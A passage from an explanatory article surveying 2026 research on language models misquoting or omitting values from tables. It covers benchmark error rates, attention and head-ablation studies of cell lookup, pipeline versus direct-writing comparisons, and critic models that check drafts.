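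The comparison shows little about diffusion as a method because LLaDA has 8 billion parameters, while GPT-2 has 117 million and GPT-Neo has 1.3 billion, and those two models are several years old. Merimi and colleagues left out larger models so that others could repeat the work on one graphics card. They didn't measure omissions.

### Lower rates for stronger models, by a narrower definition

*Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower hallucination rates for stronger models. Its test, DDR-Bench, gives a model access to a large database but no question. The model explores the data with SQL and Python, determines when to stop, and reports its findings. The databases contain hospital records (MIMIC), data from wearable devices (GLOBEM) and company accounts (10-K). Annotators examined 1,850 of these findings, and the table shows the share they counted as hallucinated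 for six of the ten models.

| Model | 10-K | GLOBEM | MIMIC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.3% | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 5.0% | 1.1% | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 7.7% | 0% | 9.1% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 8.0% | 3.9% | 5.3% | 5.7% |

These figures can't be compared with the 14% for Qwen3-8B, because the annotators counted a finding as a hallucination only if it contained a correct fact that the model couldn't have derived from its inputs. A misquoted value is false, so it doesn't count. The annotators wanted to learn whether models were drawing on memorised information about the companies and patients.

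The samples were also small, averaging about 60 findings per model and database. Even if a model had no hallucinations in 60 findings, its true rate could be up to about 5%. The paper's text gives the rates as below 5%, but two of the averages in its results are higher.

Some of the hallucinations began with omissions. Some models received only part of a patient's medication list because their SQL queries limited the number of rows returned. They then added other drugs that doctors commonly prescribe for the same condition. The additions were correct, but a model that adds drugs based on a diagnosis could just as easily list one the patient never took.

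Omissions were far more common than these hallucinations. Liu, Yu and colleagues scored each report against a checklist of facts the data could support. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, averaging 47.7%, and GPT-5.2 averaged 37.1%. In a sample of 206 missed items, 58% were missed because the model did not explore widely or deeply enough. The models had not been asked for these specific facts, so a missing item isn't always an omission in the ordinary sense. But when the researchers turned the checklist into questions for Qwen3-Next, its average rose from about 30% to only 43%.

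A stronger model may make different errors, not just fewer. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026), annotators compared T5-large with the newer Nemotron-3-Ultra on 110 sets of linked facts from WebNLG. They found unfaithful content in 14 of T5-large's texts and 9 of Nemotron's, a difference that could be due to chance. Recent models that work from a prompt made clearly fewer contradictions and altered names, which suggests that Nemotron's errors were mostly plausible details that weren't in the input. The LLM judges in the study were better at catching contradictions and altered names than these added details.

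Some strong models have been tested on whole tables, but the results measure correct answers rather than how often the models misquote or skip values. In *TABVERSE*, Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) gave 700 table questions to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which answered about 58% and 65% correctly. These scores understate how well the two models read ordinary tables. Half of the questions were chosen because these same models had often failed them in a trial run with pictures of the tables, and the scoring required an exact match with the expected answer.

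Accuracy also depends on how much a question requires beyond finding a value. *FinVerBench* (2026) cites a 2025 study, FAITH, in which the best models correctly answered 95.6% of simple lookups in financial material but almost none of the calculations with several variables.

No study appears to have published misquote or omission rates for the frontier models of late 2026, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4. The closest is *SleuthBench* (2026), which tests Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and four other models on tables with 1,000 rows. The models write Python code to analyse the table, which isn't included in the prompt, and the score is the share of questions they answer correctly. The score doesn't show whether a wrong answer came from a misread column, a missed row or a poor choice of analysis. The researchers chose this set-up because studies from 2024 had found language models unreliable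 even at looking up a cell or retrieving a row by themselves.

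## 2026: how the wrong cell is chosen inside the model

Yang and colleagues found misquoted or skipped values in 6% to 46% of responses, depending on the model. Other researchers have looked inside the models, mainly at attention, to find out how they arrive at the wrong cell.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. In each layer, attention gives every earlier token a weight, and the model mixes information from those tokens into the current one in proportion to the weights. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights.

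### Scanning the table, then narrowing down

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, recorded attention in 16 language models on 2,000 tasks. Three quarters of the tasks were questions with short answers, and the rest were claims to check against a table.

The model reportedly processes the table in three phases. In the early layers, attention covers the table broadly. In the middle layers, it concentrates on a few cells. In the late layers, it spreads out slightly again, and information from the table increasingly influences the output.

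They measured concentration with table attention entropy:

Entropy = −Σ p(j) × ln p(j)

Here p(j) is the share of the table's attention that goes to token j. One of their examples is a table of figure skating medals with 48 cells, including the headings, and the question is which nation won the most gold medals. If each cell is one token and attention is spread evenly, the entropy is

ln 48 = 3.87

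Suppose instead that the "China" cell and the "Gold" heading each get 45% of the attention, and the other 46 cells share the remaining 10%. The entropy is then

−2 × 0.45 × ln 0.45 − 0.10 × ln(0.10 ÷ 46) = 1.33

The percentages are invented, but the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B did concentrate on these two cells, and the model correctly answered China. China is also in the top row and ranked first, so this doesn't prove that the model compared the medal counts.

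Attention can also have low entropy and be on the wrong cells. If the same shares went to "Japan" and "Silver", the entropy would still be 1.33. *From Table to Cell* compares attention with cells that people marked as relevant. In Qwen3-8B, a relevant cell received more attention than an irrelevant one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The match also varied with the order of the rows.

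### Hiding the table from some layers

To test whether the models needed this attention, Wang and colleagues divided the layers of five models into four equal blocks and set all attention to the table to zero in one block at a time. Doing this in either of the first two blocks lowered scores by 44 to 65 points.

The model families differed in how much they relied on the table in later layers. TAMA, a Llama model with extra training on tables, lost 58.8 points when the table was hidden from the first block but only 6.5 when it was hidden from the last. Earlier blocks had apparently already extracted most of the necessary information. Qwen models lost many points whichever block the table was hidden from.

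The experiment shows that the models depend on the table in these layers. But cutting off the whole table is far more disruptive than giving one wrong cell too much weight, so the experiment doesn't show that misplaced attention causes ordinary errors.

### Two hundred lookup questions

A second test came closer to ordinary errors. For 200 questions that required looking up a value, the researchers checked whether the correct cell was among the 20 that received the most attention in layers 10 to 15, where attention is most concentrated.

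| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers where these layers missed the correct cell | 52.8% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy when these layers attended to the correct cell | 65.6% | 71.2% |

Misplaced attention therefore often accompanies a wrong answer. But both models still failed about 30% of the time or more when the correct cell was on the list, so finding the cell isn't enough. A cell could also easily be on the list by chance, since 20 cells picked at random from the medal table would include any particular cell 42% of the time.

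The study doesn't report how often these layers missed the correct cell when the answer was right. The table gives rough estimates, in numbers of questions, that assume accuracy on these questions was the same as on all 2,000 tasks (57% for Llama and 62% for Qwen).

| | Llama, right | Llama, wrong | Qwen, right | Qwen, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cell in the top 20 | 78 | 41 | 48 | 19 |
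| Correct cell missed | 36 | 45 | 76 | 57 |

By this estimate, Qwen's middle layers missed the correct cell in 61% of its right answers and 74% of its wrong ones. The gap is larger for Llama, at 32% and 53%. Lookup questions are probably easier than the average task, and higher accuracy would narrow both gaps.

The test may also have covered the wrong layers for Qwen. Earlier research had identified retrieval heads, a small set of attention heads that copy relevant information from the input to the output. In Qwen2.5-7B, these cluster in layers 19 to 27, well after the tested layers. That would help explain why Qwen could miss the cell in layers 10 to 15 and still answer correctly, and why it did worse when the table was hidden from its last layers.

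### Matching the row and counting to the column

To quote a cell correctly, a model has to connect the cell's value to both its row and its column. Earlier research studied how models keep such connections in ordinary text. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that a model gives an entity and its attribute the same internal tag and later uses the tag to find the attribute. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes three ways a model might find a connected item: by its group's position in the text, by the group's wording, or by a direct pointer to the item.

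Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Language Models Understand Tables?*, studied the same problem in tables. In their illustration, a table lists Alice with the hobby "Read" and a score of 96, and Bob with "Sing" and 94. Vertical bars separate the cells, and the question asks for Alice's score. Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, handles such questions in three stages:

1. In layers 1 to 16, it matches "Alice" and "score" in the question to the same words in the table.
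2. In layers 17 to 23, it locates the cell by its position. It keeps track of columns by counting the vertical bars, and the count restarts on each new line.
3. From layer 24, it passes the value, 96, to the output.

The researchers tested this account by switching off attention heads in the model. Switching off the 20 heads that best matched row names reduced accuracy from 94.4% to 5.2%. Switching off the 20 that best matched column names lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, less than the 13.8-point drop from switching off 20 random heads. The model therefore seems to find rows mainly by their wording and columns mainly by counting.

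The researchers also shifted the model's focus sideways by adding the average difference between its internal states for neighbouring columns to the state for the target cell. Adding this difference once shifted the model towards the next column, and adding it twice shifted it by two columns. A wrong internal column number can therefore cause a wrong-column error, although the experiment doesn't show how often this happens naturally.

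Matching by wording fails when two rows look alike, as Oliveira's result and his team's do in the runner's table, and counting becomes harder in a wide table. The row and column numbers that the researchers read from the model's internal states were further from the true ones in larger tables.

### The same table written in two directions

Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, tested how the order of the text affects these errors. They wrote each table either row by row, with the headings listed once at the top, or column by column, with each heading beside its values. Every table had 256 cells. For each question, they gave a value from one column and asked for the value in another column of the same row.

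The results below are for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on the combinations where it was least accurate. The last column shows its accuracy on the same tables written in the other direction.

| Table | Written | Right row | Right column | Right cell | Right cell, other direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rows, 64 columns | Row by row | 69.0% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 42.0% |
| 64 rows, 4 columns | Column by column | 7.0% | 77.0% | 6.7% | 49.0% |

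In wide tables written row by row, the model usually chose a value from the correct row but almost never from the correct column. In tall tables written column by column, it had the opposite problem. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

Ma and colleagues conclude that models recover a connection more reliably when the text keeps the connected parts close together. They didn't examine the models' internals, but their results fit the counting account. A model reading a wide table row by row may have to count past dozens of separators to match a value to its heading.

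Most systems write tables row by row, so wrong columns should be more common than wrong rows. *ViTaB-A* (2026) asked models to cite the cells behind an answer. For tables in Markdown and in images, the models identified the correct row about 1.3 to 2 times as often as the correct column. The pattern didn't hold for JSON, which can repeat the column name beside every value.

### Where the cell is in the table

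Shuffling a table's rows and columns can make models' answers worse, which suggests that models don't rely only on names and accurate counting. *The Power of Order* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tables with about ten rows and five columns, leaving out questions that depend on order, such as what the last row contains. An LLM judge scored the answers from 0 to 1. On WikiTQ, shuffling lowered the score from 0.46 to 0.31 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.47 to 0.33 for Qwen2.5-14B.

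Reversing the columns changes the word order in every row, and it generally did more harm than reversing the rows, which leaves the text of each row intact. In one example, a harmful rearrangement also drew the model's attention away from the row with the answer.

Accuracy also depends on the cell's position in the table. In *NeedleInATable*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked models for the cell at a given row and column number, in tables from 8 × 8 to 32 × 32. The models, including GPT-4o, did best on the first and last rows and worst in the middle, and their accuracy fell as the tables grew. *Uncovering Limitations of Large Language Models in Information Seeking from Tables* (2024) reported a similar pattern in tables with only seven rows.

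Most models have much more trouble finding a cell by number than by name. In *NeedleInATable*, GPT-4o averaged 26.0% when given row and column numbers and 68.3% on ordinary lookup questions. Some of these errors may come from numbering the rows incorrectly. When Ahsan and colleagues told models that the heading doesn't count as a row and that numbering starts at zero, GPT-5.2's score for identifying a table's first cell rose by 83.8 points. But a numbering mistake should affect every row, so it wouldn't explain why the middle rows are hardest.

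Selecting content before writing doesn't necessarily avoid this bias. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) examines embedding models, which convert tables into lists of numbers so that a search system can compare them with a question. Rows near the heading influenced the results more than rows further down. A pipeline that uses such a search could therefore miss a table because the relevant row is too far down.

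### Why a model repeats its first mistake

Yang and colleagues think Qwen3-8B repeatedly miscounted the track cyclists' results because it relied more on its own text than on the table. The attention measurements offer some support for this explanation. Wang and colleagues compared direct answers with answers that followed written reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy, from 69.8% to 82.3% for Table-R1-7B. But while the models wrote the final answer, their middle and late layers gave slightly less attention to the table than without reasoning. The researchers suggest that these layers used the reasoning text instead. If so, a value misquoted in the reasoning could reach the answer without another check against the table.

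In preliminary experiments, Yang and colleagues increased a model's attention to the whole table just before it cited a value, and this reduced later errors. They give no figures, didn't repeat the test on a larger scale, and didn't investigate the causes. They link the errors to insufficient attention, while Wang and colleagues argue that where the model attends matters more than how much. The two views are compatible, because raising the weight of every cell equally wouldn't change which cell ranks highest but would give the table more weight relative to the model's earlier text.

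### Omissions in longer answers

Most of these studies used short answers, often a single cell, and open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. They therefore reveal more about wrong values than about missing ones.

Zhang and colleagues provide the closest evidence on omissions, because they also asked for values from several rows at once. Qwen3-4B used the same row-matching heads for all of them, and switching those heads off cut accuracy from 81.8% to 0.4%. The 81.8% is lower than the 94.4% for single cells, but that needn't mean there is a separate fault, since three independent lookups at 94.4% would all succeed only 84% of the time. The accuracy figure doesn't distinguish missing values from wrong ones.

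Writing a paragraph also requires a model to decide which facts matter and keep track of those it has already used. The cell-lookup experiments test neither ability, and Wang and colleagues leave table summarisation to future work.

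## 2026: selecting first, writing directly or checking afterwards

In many comparisons of pipelines and end-to-end models, the two systems also differed in their writing model or its training. *A Comparative Evaluation of End-to-End and Pipeline Approaches for Summarisation* (Same, Mahamood and Kamath, 2026) used the same writing model and prompt in both designs, and repeated the comparison with six models from the GPT-OSS, Llama and Qwen families.

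The task was to write short highlights of books from their descriptions and Amazon reviews. Some highlights covered a broad theme, such as the author or genre, and others a specific category, such as novels set in Edinburgh. The end-to-end system received the description and reviews together. The pipeline first discarded very short reviews and those whose tone didn't match their star rating. A small version of GPT-5 then sorted the remaining sentences by theme, and the writing model received only the sentences for the relevant theme.

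An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared pairs of highlights without knowing which system had written them. It also checked each highlight separately against the description and reviews. The first row of the table covers the 2,938 pairs in which the judge chose a winner.

| Measure | Broad themes | Specific categories | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end text preferred | 65.9% | 51.6% | 62.8% |
| Fully faithful, end-to-end | 69.7% | 87.0% | 73.8% |
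| Fully faithful, pipeline | 75.6% | 85.3% | 77.4% |
| Unsupported additions, end-to-end | 17.0% | 4.0% | 13.9% |
| Unsupported additions, pipeline | 11.6% | 3.4% | 10.1% |
| Contradictions, end-to-end | 11.0% | 8.7% | 10.5% |
| Contradictions, pipeline | 11.0% | 10.8% | 11.0% |

The pipeline was more faithful than the end-to-end system only because it added fewer unsupported claims on broad themes. Both contradicted their sources about equally often. Selecting sentences in advance apparently led the models to add fewer unsupported claims, but not to misstate the selected sentences less often. For specific categories, neither system added much, and the difference between them disappeared.

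The judge preferred the end-to-end highlights mainly because they were more informative, but specific claims are also more likely to be wrong. For Graham Greene's *The Heart of the Matter*, the pipeline wrote only that the book has a foreign setting, like his other novels. The end-to-end system named *A Burnt-Out Case* as the book before it, and the judge chose this highlight for its detail. But *A Burnt-Out Case* came out in 1960, twelve years after *The Heart of the Matter*.

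The choice of model mattered more than the design. The two Llama models wrote fully faithful highlights 81% and 90% of the time, compared with 63% and 72% for the two GPT-OSS models. That gap of about 18 points is five times the gap between the designs. The pipeline didn't help small models more than large ones, although Same and colleagues had expected it to.

These results may not carry over to tables, because reviews have no rows or columns to confuse. The judge also didn't penalise omissions, so a highlight could be fully faithful and contain almost no information. No human ratings confirm the judge's verdicts, and at least one looks doubtful. A highlight of Terry Pratchett's *Guards! Guards!* says correctly that the book follows two earlier novels in its series. The judge marked this as a contradiction, saying that the highlight called the book a prequel. That claim may have been in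 the highlight's title, which the paper doesn't print.

### Sports reports from smaller tables

*Tree-of-Text* (Chiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a pipeline that writes full match reports from sports tables. Like TaPERA, which answers questions, it uses Python to work on the data. A language model plans up to five operations, such as picking a table, filtering rows or counting values, and Python carries them out. The model then plans further operations on each smaller table, up to five levels deep. Finally, it writes a short text about each resulting table and merges these texts into one report.

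Chiang and colleagues compared this with direct prompting, in which the model reads all the tables and writes the report in one step. Both systems used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. As in the study by Wiseman and colleagues, a program extracted facts from each report and compared them with the tables and with a human-written report. The table below shows error rates calculated from the published scores.

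| Sport | System | Stated facts not in the tables | Human report's facts left out | Time per report | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badminton | Direct | 17.3% | 24.1% | 7.5 s | $0.0009 |
| Badminton | Tree-of-Text | 4.2% | 14.8% | 29.0 s | $0.0057 |
| Basketball | Direct | 5.9% | 37.0% | 5.6 s | $0.0006 |
| Basketball | Tree-of-Text | 4.9% | 44.1% | 33.6 s | $0.0077 |
| Baseball | Direct | 12.3% | 38.1% | 12.1 s | $0.0015 |
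| Baseball | Tree-of-Text | 13.0% | 36.6% | 29.2 s | $0.0068 |

Tree-of-Text reduced both kinds of error substantially only in badminton. In basketball, it stated fewer facts than direct prompting (35 per report versus 47) and left out more of what the human reporters included. In baseball, the two systems were about equal.

The badminton results are also the least reliable. They come from nine matches and a single run. There was too little data to train an extraction program, so a language model extracted the facts. Its instructions, as printed in the paper, were to leave out any fact that isn't in the tables. If it had always followed them, it would never have reported a wrong fact, so the error rates count only the cases where it didn't. In later tests in the paper, with what appears to be the same set-up, 6% of the human report's facts were left out instead of 14.8%.

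Human counts are better evidence. Three annotators counted the supported and contradicted facts in reports from Tree-of-Text and from a prompt that asked the model to reason step by step before writing. In badminton, contradicted facts made up 11% of the total for Tree-of-Text and 39% for the step-by-step prompt. In basketball, the figures were 3% and 17%. In baseball, both were 11%, but Tree-of-Text's reports contained only about half as many supported facts.

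Running the calculations in Python didn't remove every numerical error. One Tree-of-Text report describes a badminton semi-final in which Akane Yamaguchi beat Chen Yufei 21–11, 21–13. It gives the score correctly but says that Yamaguchi won 16 rallies in the first game. Every rally is worth a point, so she must have won 21.

### A table too large for the prompt

Selecting first is harder to avoid when a table doesn't fit in the prompt. Datta, Venkatramanan and colleagues (2026), in *EpiNarrate*, generated summaries of COVID-19 projections. They describe a moderately sized example with 5 scenarios, 3 outcomes, 4 population groups, 50 regions, 52 weeks and 23 levels of uncertainty, which makes

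5 × 3 × 4 × 50 × 52 × 23 = 3,588,000 values

(They give the total as about 1.6 million.)

Datta and colleagues' pipeline, EpiNarrate, runs on Gemma 4, an open-weight model. It follows rules about which scenarios it may compare, such as two that differ in only one respect. It calculates the differences, selects the most striking ones and then writes the summary. Datta and colleagues compared it with directly prompted GPT-5.5 on three rounds of projections. A language model checked the numerical claims in each summary and estimated how many of the experts' main findings the summary covered.

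| Round | Correct claims, GPT-5.5 | Correct claims, EpiNarrate | Coverage, GPT-5.5 | Coverage, EpiNarrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100% of 15 | 100% of 26 | 28% | 62% |
| 18 | 88% of 28 | 89% of 34 | 40% | 44% |
| 19 | 100% of 13 | 100% of 30 | 35% | 78% |

GPT-5.5 was about as accurate as the EpiNarrate pipeline but left out more of the experts' findings, partly because it received only a sample of the table and couldn't report values outside it. EpiNarrate also received the experts' summaries of earlier rounds so that it could copy their style, and these may have given it clues about what experts usually report.

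Dividing the work into steps wasn't enough by itself to cover most of the findings. A simpler pipeline, in which the same Gemma model planned the content and then wrote it up, covered 33% of the findings in one round and none in the other two. When Datta and colleagues removed the part of EpiNarrate that describes how the scenarios relate to each other, its coverage fell from 78% to 28%.

### A critic that rejects drafts

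In a third design, one model writes directly and a second model, the critic, compares the draft with the table. Yang and colleagues, who measured how often models misquote or skip table values, tested two ways of using a critic.

In the first, called filtering, a model answers each question eight times, and the system keeps the responses in which the critic finds the fewest errors. Their answers can still differ, because a model can quote the table correctly and then reason badly. The system can then choose the most common answer by majority vote.

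The table shows accuracy on WikiTQ questions for which at least one of the eight responses contained a data referencing error and at least one did not. Filtering has the most effect on these questions.

| Model | Average response | Filtering | Majority vote | Filtering, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 70.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.5% | 61.8% | 62.1% | 65.8% |
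| Llama4-Scout | 57.0% | 69.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |

For the first two models, a majority vote without a critic worked as well as filtering. Combining the two worked better still, but adding the critic improved on the vote alone by only about three or four points, compared with nine for Llama4-Scout. Over all WikiTQ questions, filtering raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy by only about two points.

The second method, resampling, checks a response while the model is still writing it. The system splits the response at each "Wait", as in the error counts. If the critic finds an error in a piece, the model rewrites that piece, up to eight times, before continuing. This can stop a model from building on its own mistake, which Qwen3-8B did when it skipped the same cycling result in every recount.

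Yang and colleagues tried resampling with two critics. The strong critic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, received the correct answer to each question. The small critic, a version of Qwen3-4B that they had trained for the task, did not. The table covers five of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy, no critic | Accuracy, strong critic | Accuracy, small critic | Error rate, no critic | Error rate, small critic |
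|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WikiTQ | 77.1% | 78.9% | 78.3% | 14.0% | 10.1% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B, WikiTQ | 49.5% | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 30.6% |
| Llama4-Scout, WikiTQ | 55.7% | 61.9% | 58.5% | 46.5% | 36.9% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B, TableBench | 54.8% | 66.7% | 61.7% | 46.9% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, FinQA | 63.2% | 63.6% | 63.5% | 33.6% | 31.2% |

The largest gain in accuracy, 11.96 points, came from the strong critic with Distill-Qwen-7B on TableBench. The method doesn't change the generating model, so the model was able to write a correct version but hadn't done so the first time.

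### What the correct answer gives away

The strong critic, Claude, was given the correct answer, which nobody has when a system is in real use, so its results show roughly how much this kind of checking could achieve, not what a user would get. It still passed some wrong answers that came from a miscalculation. But when Qwen3-8B misread the Soviet Union's seven gold medals as silver, Claude accepted the number until it learned that the answer was Sweden. If the critic checks drafts more closely when they are heading for a wrong answer, repeated attempts will favour the right one.

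Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and a newer model might find more errors even without the answer, so this isn't an upper limit for all critics.

The small critic learned from Claude's verdicts on Qwen3-8B's responses. It first imitated 2,000 of them, then practised on 5,712 more pieces of text, with a reward for each correct verdict. On a test set in which half the pieces contained errors, its F-score rose from 69.5% to 78.2%. If its precision and recall are equal, it misses about 22% of the faulty pieces and rejects about 22% of the sound ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pieces contain an error:

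Faulty pieces rejected = 0.78 × 50 = 39

Sound pieces rejected = 0.22 × 950 = 209

Most rejections would then be mistaken. They take extra time but probably do little harm, because the model only has to write the piece again. The 11 faulty pieces that the critic accepts do more damage, since they stay in the response.

With this critic, the number of Qwen3-8B's WikiTQ responses containing an error fell from about 610 to 438 out of 4,344. Only about 48 more answers were correct, partly because many of the original errors hadn't affected the answer. The drop in errors may be somewhat exaggerated, because the critic had learned from Claude, which Yang and colleagues also used to count errors. Accuracy, which doesn't depend on Claude's judgement, rose in all nine combinations.

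Yang and colleagues also tried training the critic with fewer resources, using artificial errors made by swapping values or deleting rows. The resulting critic did worse than the untrained model on company reports and on Llama4-Scout's responses, apparently because it had learned to spot the artificial errors better than real ones.

### One medal table, three designs

The medal table that Qwen3-8B misread is small enough to compare the three designs on a single question. These are its first six rows, without the bronze medals and totals. The other four countries each won at most two silver medals.

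| Nation | Gold | Silver |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | \*7\* | 3 |
| Austria | 4 | 3 |
| Finland | 3 | 3 |
| Switzerland | 3 | 2 |
| Sweden | 2 | 4 |
| United States | 2 | 3 |

Suppose a reader asks which country won the most silver medals and which countries came next. The correct answer is Sweden with four, followed by the Soviet Union, Austria, Finland and the United States with three each. The table below shows how a pipeline or a critic could handle three faulty answers that a model might give when writing directly.

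| Faulty answer | Selecting first | Checking afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union won the most, with seven. | Prevents it if the selector drops the gold column | Can catch it by looking up one cell |
| Sweden won four, and Austria, Finland and the United States won three. | Prevents it if the selector keeps every row with three silvers | Can catch it only by going through the whole column |
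| Sweden won the most, with four. | Prevents it if the plan covers both halves of the question | Can catch it only by comparing the answer with the question |

A pipeline can also cause these errors. If it sorts by the gold column, it will put the Soviet Union first. If it keeps only the top three rows, the text will omit some of the countries tied for second place. But a person can at least inspect the selected rows.

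A critic can send a draft back for revision but can't repair it. The critics that Yang and colleagues tested would probably accept the answer that names only Sweden, because they check for omissions only in lists.

Direct writing uses the least computation because it needs only one response and no further steps. Tree-of-Text cost 5 to 12 times as much as direct prompting, but it wrote whole match reports, and a short answer would need fewer steps. Filtering needs eight responses and at least eight checks. Resampling needs at least one check for each piece of the response, plus any rewriting.

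### Why a critic overlooks missing facts

A critic can check a stated value by looking for it in the table. But to detect that the Soviet Union is missing, it first has to work out which countries belong in the answer, the same task the writing model got wrong.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that models had trouble detecting omissions even when they could compare the complete text with the shortened one. Three models had F-scores close to 99.5% when finding lines added to poems, but averaged only about 45% when finding lines removed from them. Fu and colleagues suggest that attention is part of the cause, because a model can attend to a word but not to a gap. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved the results considerably, but a critic can't use this remedy because the locations of the gaps aren't given in advance. These models are now old, but later studies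 found the same weakness in other tasks.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied answer keys, which list the answers a grader should accept. Models reviewing a key detected wrong items six to seven times as often as missing ones. They also raised false alarms about correct keys. After subtracting these false alarms, the detection rates were 30% for wrong items and 9% for missing ones.

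The most detailed test used notes of medical consultations. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, took accurate notes and either removed one fact or added or altered one. They measured how often an LLM judge scored the flawed note below the original, where guessing would give 50%. Across eight versions of the judge, this happened 79% to 94% of the time for added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% of the time for omissions. Asking the judge to look for missing information, or asking it eight times, didn't make it usable on single notes. The best version that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones.

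Doctors don't seem to have this particular weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught a quarter to a third of the errors, whether omissions or false statements.

Turning the search for omissions into a series of lookups helped. The judge first listed the facts in the transcript of the consultation, then checked whether each one was in the note. A pipeline that worked this way flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that asked for the same two steps flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost. Both methods therefore missed more than 60% of the notes with omissions.

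Before reading a draft answer to a table question, the critic would have to list the facts the answer needs, which is content selection again. Its list could omit the Soviet Union, as a pipeline's selector can, and the critic would then accept an answer that omits it too.
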